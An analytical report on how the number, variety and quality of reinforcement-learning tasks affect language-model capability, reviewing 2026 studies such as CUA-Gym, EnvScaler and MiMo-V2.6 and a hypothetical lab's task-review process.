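Five of the 12 people in the central unit review tasks for about 30 hours a week each, or 150 hours in total. The four expert domains submit 60 tasks a week, or about 3,000 a year, which their $7 million would cover at roughly $2,300 each. Testing the grader and reading some attempts takes an hour and a half per task, so these tasks take up 90 hours. The reviewers spend the other 60 hours on a sample of 60 coding tasks from a pipeline that makes 2,000 a week. If they find faults in six of the 60, the true rate is probably between 5% and 20%. That could mean 100 to 400 bad tasks in the week's batch, so the reviewers should send it back.

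Another five people maintain the shared software, including a single copy of each office program that several domains need. The unit's head and one researcher set the training mix, starting with 35% for coding, 20% for finance, 15% for customer service, 10% each for law and biology, and 10% in reserve. Every quarter they train a small model with and without each domain's newest tasks, then give the reserve to the domain whose tasks helped most. A team that thinks its share is too small can ask for another trial, but it can't change the mix by submitting more tasks.

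The lab can loosen these rules as it learns which teams are reliable. If the share of the finance team's tasks that fail review stays below 5% for three months, the central unit could check only a sample and let the team accept the rest. It should be slower to do this for law, where a flawed rubric is harder to spot. If the law team's tasks keep failing because its copy of a document system loses files, the software group should fix the copy before the lab hires more lawyers.

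## What the evidence says about the effect on capability

The quarterly trial in that hypothetical lab, which trains a small model with and without a domain's newest tasks, resembles the experiment that would show how much tasks affect capability. In that experiment, a researcher would train several copies of one model with the same compute, changing only the number or quality of the tasks, then score the copies on work unlike the training tasks. The researcher would repeat the whole process a few times.

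Each condition rules out a different mistake. If compute is not equal, a gain may come from longer training. If the test resembles the training tasks, a high score may mean only that the model has learned patterns specific to those tasks. A result from fine-tuning may not hold for reinforcement learning. No public study appears to meet every condition with a frontier model, but several from 2026 meet most of them with smaller models.

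### Scores before and after training

The simplest evidence compares a model with itself. Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, had an AI pipeline write 3,255 tasks for the command line, such as organising files and analysing logs. The pipeline kept a task only if OpenAI's o3 solved it at least once in 16 attempts. They then trained three small models:

| Model | New tasks from the same pipeline | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
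|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% → 53.3% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, already fine-tuned | 42.6% → 59.0% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

The Terminal-Bench 2.0 column is the better test because people wrote that benchmark's 89 tasks. Qwen2.5-7B gained 42.6 percentage points on the pipeline's own tasks but only 1.2 on Terminal-Bench, or about one more task solved. The paper concludes that simple reinforcement learning succeeds "when environments scale", but the researchers never varied the number of tasks, so 300 might have worked as well as 3,255.

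In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) did vary the number of environments, but only in fine-tuning. They generated 191 environments, each a small program with its own data and about 19 tools, for roughly $1 apiece. They then trained a small model to imitate a larger model's attempts in some or all of the environments set aside for fine-tuning. The small model's scores on two tests of tool use rose fastest over the first 20 environments, then more slowly. The smaller sets presumably also contained fewer attempts to imitate, so the results don't separate the effect of more varied environments from the effect of more training data.

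Their reinforcement-learning results are again before-and-after scores. Without any fine-tuning first, Qwen3-8B improved from 28.9 to 37.6 on BFCL, a benchmark of tool use over several turns of conversation, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B improved only from 9.8 to 12.1. The same tasks evidently help some starting models much more than others.

### More tasks

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, come closest to the ideal test of how the number of tasks affects capability. Their pipeline generates tasks in desktop programs and copied websites, each with a program that grades it. They trained the same fine-tuned model in separate runs on about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 of these tasks, with identical settings. The model began at about 53% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer use. The run with 12,000 tasks reached the highest score and was still improving, while the two smaller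 runs levelled off closer to the starting score.

After the same number of training steps, a model trained on 1,400 tasks has attempted each one about nine times as often as a model trained on 12,000. The experiment therefore fairly compares adding new tasks with repeating old ones, and adding new tasks worked better. But OSWorld covers many of the same kinds of program as the training tasks, and the researchers ran their largest experiments only once.

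*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit from adding more problems. The team, at Meta's research lab FAIR, trained Qwen3-8B on either 25,000 or 81,000 real programming problems, three times each. Scores levelled off early in both cases, and more than tripling the number of problems did little to help. As training went on, the model's answers became more alike, which left fewer new approaches for the reward to strengthen.

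These results are compatible if 1,400 tasks are few enough to exhaust and 25,000 programming puzzles already teach most of what such puzzles can. They also fit the warning in Barber and Denain's Epoch AI article that extra compute may be wasted without diverse, high-quality tasks. Sancaktar and colleagues added 20,000 generated problems, in a somewhat different format, to the 25,000 real ones. With no increase in total training, training on this mixture gave better results on most coding measures than training on the 81,000 real problems.

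The size of a collection can also overstate how many tasks a model trained on, because a short run uses only part of it. *AgentMercury* (2026) describes 43,300 generated business tasks, but its reinforcement-learning run used only 3,200 of them, or 7.4%.

Labs use tasks much faster than small experiments do. Each training step for *MiMo-V2.6* used 1,568 prompts, so two steps used nearly as many as the whole *AgentMercury* run. Thirty steps would need about 47,000 prompts if none repeated. A small experiment whose results level off at a few thousand tasks therefore can't show that a lab has enough tasks.

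### More variety

Sancaktar and colleagues also varied the number of kinds of problem while keeping the total at 20,000. One model was trained only on writing programs to match examples of input and output. Another was trained equally on four kinds of problem: writing programs, predicting a program's output, working out which input produced a given output, and finding inputs that made a test fail. The second model did significantly better on mathematics, which neither set of problems included. On coding, it was slightly less likely to succeed on a single attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts.

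Other studies give clearer evidence that very narrow training does harm than that ever more variety helps. *POSEIDON* (2026) builds scientific tasks from code repositories. A model trained on tasks from only 20% of the repositories, with the same amount of training data, did about as well as the untrained model or worse on two medical and biological benchmarks. With more repositories, it clearly improved. *CLI-Gym* (2026) reports a similar benefit when a fixed set of 100 recorded attempts at command-line tasks was drawn from more repositories. Adding more attempts stopped helping after about 200.

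The gain from using more types of task can also be tiny. *Forge* (2026) trained models on optimisation puzzles and tested them on other subjects. Training on ten types of puzzle produced an average score of 53.6, compared with 53.0 for three types and the same total amount of data. This small difference is weak support for the paper's claim that variety improves generalisation more than quantity does.

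Some papers claim more about the benefits of varied environments than their experiments can show. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 3,000 recorded attempts from either 10 or 80 environments, and using 80 helped modestly. Doubling the attempts to 6,000, still from 80 environments, helped substantially more. They argue that more attempts can't make up for a lack of variety, but they would have needed to try 6,000 attempts from 10 environments to show this, and they didn't.

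*EnvFactory* (2026) has a similar problem. It reports diminishing returns because scores improved more from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85. But the second increase added only ten environments, compared with 25 in the first, so a smaller gain was to be expected even without diminishing returns.

### Better tasks

The best evidence on task quality comes from two studies described earlier. Models trained on tasks that Zhang, Xu and colleagues audited, or that Ye and colleagues checked, performed better than models trained on unchecked tasks. Both teams tested on separate coding benchmarks, but neither tested whether the benefit extended to other kinds of work.

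The difficulty of the tasks also affects how much models improve. Sancaktar and colleagues trained models on 3,036 problems that were all easy, all medium or all hard. Easy problems brought quick gains, but medium ones produced equal or better results overall and larger gains on harder tests. Models learned slowly from hard problems because they rarely solved any.

*EnvHarness* (August 2026) proposes fitting tasks to one model's weaknesses. An AI studies the model's attempts, then changes an existing environment but not its grader. For example, if a coding model tends to submit untested repairs, the altered environment refuses any submission until the model has run the tests.

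The researchers compared three sources of practice for SWE-bench Verified, using 300 environments from each. The model's score rose from 47.67% to 54.79% with the altered environments, 52.13% with the originals and 50.37% with ones from a separate generator. The practice did not change the model's weights. Another process turned the model's attempts into 15 short pieces of written advice, which it could look up during the test. The comparison therefore shows that practice aimed at a model's weaknesses yields more useful advice, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning on the same environments would produce a better model.

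*EnvHarness* also includes a small test that did change the model's weights, with mixed results. After training in the altered environments, Qwen3-8B completed 87.9% of household tasks like those in training, compared with 81.4% after training in the originals. Its success rate was slightly lower on unfamiliar types of household task (88.8% against 89.6%) and slightly higher on a shopping test (67.4% against 66.0%).

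None of the main comparisons passes every part of the ideal test:

| Comparison | Reinforcement learning? | What stayed equal | Test unlike the training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: 1,400 to 12,000 tasks | Yes | Starting model and settings | No, similar programs |
| Sancaktar and colleagues: 25,000 or 81,000 problems | Yes | Starting model and method | Partly, mathematics as well as code |
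| Sancaktar and colleagues: one or four kinds of problem | Yes | 20,000 problems | Partly, mathematics as well as code |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues: original or audited tasks | Yes | 512 tasks of similar difficulty | No, other coding tasks |
| *EnvHarness*: three sources of practice | No, written advice | 300 environments | No, other coding tasks |

### What whole models can show

Labs' results are more relevant to the frontier because labs train much larger models for much longer, but the results are also harder to interpret. The best-known example is OpenAI's 18 months of progress on a single pretrained model, which Kourabi and Patel identify as GPT-4o. They attribute the gains to more reinforcement-learning compute and other post-training.

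If they are right, a lab can improve a model enormously without a new round of pretraining. But they attribute the gains to compute, and OpenAI was also buying large amounts of data, changing its methods and letting models reason for longer. Kourabi and Patel add that OpenAI feeds data from its programmes back into midtraining, so the later models may have started reinforcement learning from a different point, even if they all descended from GPT-4o. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much worse GPT-5 would have been with half the tasks and the same compute.

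Google's experience suggests that tasks are not the only route to better models. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google used less than 5% as much compute to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pretrain it, and say the company gained a great deal from larger pretraining. They also believe that access to environments played a "huge part" in improving two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, but they don't compare these models with versions trained without the environments.

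Xiaomi has published much better data in *MiMo-V2.6*, which tracks scores on DeepSWE, the benchmark of long coding jobs, throughout reinforcement learning. The Pro model's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and the score of the smaller Flash model, whose run cost $0.9 million, rose from 48.7 to 65.7. These are large gains, but the data don't isolate the effect of adding tasks, because compute increased at the same time and Xiaomi had also expanded its environments and its grading. The models' attempts also grew longer, which may account for some of the improvement.

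Xiaomi's previous model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 19.0 on DeepSWE. V2.6-Pro was already 39 points ahead before its main reinforcement-learning run, which added another 14, so most of the improvement between generations came from something other than that run. Some of the earlier gain could still have come from tasks, because midtraining included records of agents at work, and those agents needed tasks to work on.

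Xiaomi could have separated the effects by repeating the run with half as many tasks and the same compute. For the Pro model, that would have cost about $2.6 million more and produced a model the company expected to be worse. This gives labs a reason to skip such experiments or run them only on small models.

### Meta's and Google's coding results

Meta and Google both reorganised to improve their coding models, but their results don't appear to offer a natural experiment. *Meta turns its engineers into trainers in coding race* (Li, 2026) reported in August that Meta was combining its internal training campaign with a public product launch. Saba says engineers' corrections have helped, but Meta doesn't appear to have published scores for the same model with and without its employees' tasks, or for comparable coding models from before and after the transfers.

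Google's record has the same gap. A better coding score for Gemini 4 wouldn't fill it, because several of the company's changes overlapped with that model's training.

Even comparable scores from before and after the reorganisations would not show that they worked, because a company that is behind can often improve by copying methods that have worked elsewhere. Xiaomi gained more than 50 points on DeepSWE in one generation, with no known transfer of thousands of engineers. If Meta's next model gained 30 points, drafting engineers might have helped, made no difference or even slowed Meta down by taking people from other work.

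A more useful comparison would replace the employees' tasks in one training run with an equal number of generated or purchased ones. Meta has the compute to do this on a small model. It could also learn from the result whether its engineers' tasks were better than those it could have bought, which matters more to the decision than whether the tasks helped at all.

### Whether training only brings out existing abilities

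Some sceptics argue that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, making good answers more common without teaching the model much that is new. The training algorithm can only strengthen something the model has done in at least one rollout. The reward also carries little information. The essay *RL Environments are the new data labelling* points out that it may show that a 17-step solution was correct without showing which step made it work.

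If the untrained model, given many attempts, eventually solves the same problems as the trained model, training has mainly made success more frequent. Song and colleagues tested untrained Qwen3-8B on a sample of 50 generated tasks. It scored 57.8 on average, but 69.4 when they counted only the best of its eight attempts at each task. A training method that only made the model's best attempts typical would therefore raise its average by 11.6 points and look very successful.

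*Endless Terminals* also fits the sceptics' view. Many of the model's remaining failures were in specialised fields such as code-breaking and bioinformatics, where it lacked knowledge that practice with file and log commands didn't supply.

Sancaktar and colleagues' results point the other way, though not decisively. Training on four kinds of problem raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer in ten attempts, though the chance of success on a single attempt fell slightly. That is hard to explain if training only makes the model's most common answers more common. But ten attempts are too few to show that an ability is new. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 5% chance of solving it in ten attempts, but a 99% chance in 1,000.

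On long jobs, making a model more reliable at steps it can already do can amount to a new capability for users. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will finish about 1% of such jobs. If training raises its success rate on each step to 98%, it will finish about 67%.

It also makes further learning possible. At a 1% success rate, only about one group of 16 rollouts in six contains a success, while at 67% nearly every group contains both successes and failures. The model can then learn from longer jobs that it would almost never have completed before. The first round of training may only have made existing skills more reliable, but after several rounds the model may be doing work that the original would not have managed in any realistic number of attempts.

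The sceptics' argument is most useful for predicting where tasks will work. Practice can help a lot when a model already succeeds sometimes, but if the model lacks the basic knowledge, a lab will probably do better to teach that in pretraining or midtraining before paying for thousands of tasks.

### Whether gains stay narrow

There is good evidence that training can improve a model on the tasks it practises but not on others. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that in preliminary experiments, scores in unfamiliar environments fell as scores in the training environments rose. In *Forge*, success on the practised puzzles was 72.6% after training in one stage and 93.0% after training in several stages. The average score on other subjects was almost the same, at 53.4 and 53.6 respectively.

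In computer use, the gains from training partly carried over to new websites. After training on nearly 11,000 *CUA-Gym* tasks, the smaller of two models gained 7.6 points on OSWorld-Verified and the larger gained 10.4. On WebArena, whose websites were not among those copied for training, the smaller model gained 3.7 points, about half as much, and the larger gained 2.0, about a fifth as much.

Other results are more encouraging. Song and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the half of their environments that most resembled the BFCL test, and then on the half that least resembled it. The scores were nearly the same, so the model apparently learned general habits of tool use. Training also raised the DeepSWE score of Xiaomi's model from about 50% to 66% in three coding harnesses it had not trained with. This is useful to customers, who choose their own tools, but the result covers only coding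 tasks.

Gains can therefore extend beyond the kinds of task used in training, though they shrink as tasks become less similar to those. Training on several kinds of coding problem can help with mathematics, and practice on copies of websites can help a little on other websites. None of these studies shows that more coding tasks would make a model better at negotiating a contract, so a lab that wants a model to do that still has good reason to obtain tasks that involve negotiation.

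### Whether better environments were already part of the trend

Even if better tasks improve models, they may not speed up progress. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research responded to people who expected a sudden jump in capability once labs replaced their poor environments with good ones. He thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements would be needed just to maintain the pace.

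He considered the reply that labs had only recently begun to take environments seriously. If so, he argued, the extra effort would come from other work that was nearly as valuable, so the overall trend would change little. Most of the studies above compare more or better tasks with fewer or worse ones. His argument is a useful correction because a lab has to compare work on tasks with whatever else it could do with the same people and money.

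Progress since then has been faster than Greenblatt expected, at least for software. He assumed that progress would continue at the old rate and extrapolated that within three years models would complete half of the easily checked tasks that take a professional a month. This implies that the length of task they can manage doubles about every six months. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

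That doesn't prove that environments caused the acceleration. Labs also increased compute, improved pretraining and used AI for more of their own research, all of which could have sped up progress. Greenblatt's argument was about only one proposed cause.

He was also too cautious about automation. In September 2025 he thought AI would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly by itself, and guessed that it might be able to in about three years. Within about a year, Alibaba and Xiaomi had agents doing most of that work for coding. The faults in their tasks make it debatable whether the work was high-quality, and he did expect AI to help people build environments well before it could do so alone. If models keep getting better at making and checking tasks, each generation could help train the next. He recognised that this could accelerate progress, but expected any such effect to build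 gradually. The 2026 results are consistent with that, since the pipelines clearly produce useful tasks but nobody has measured how much they speed up a frontier lab's progress.
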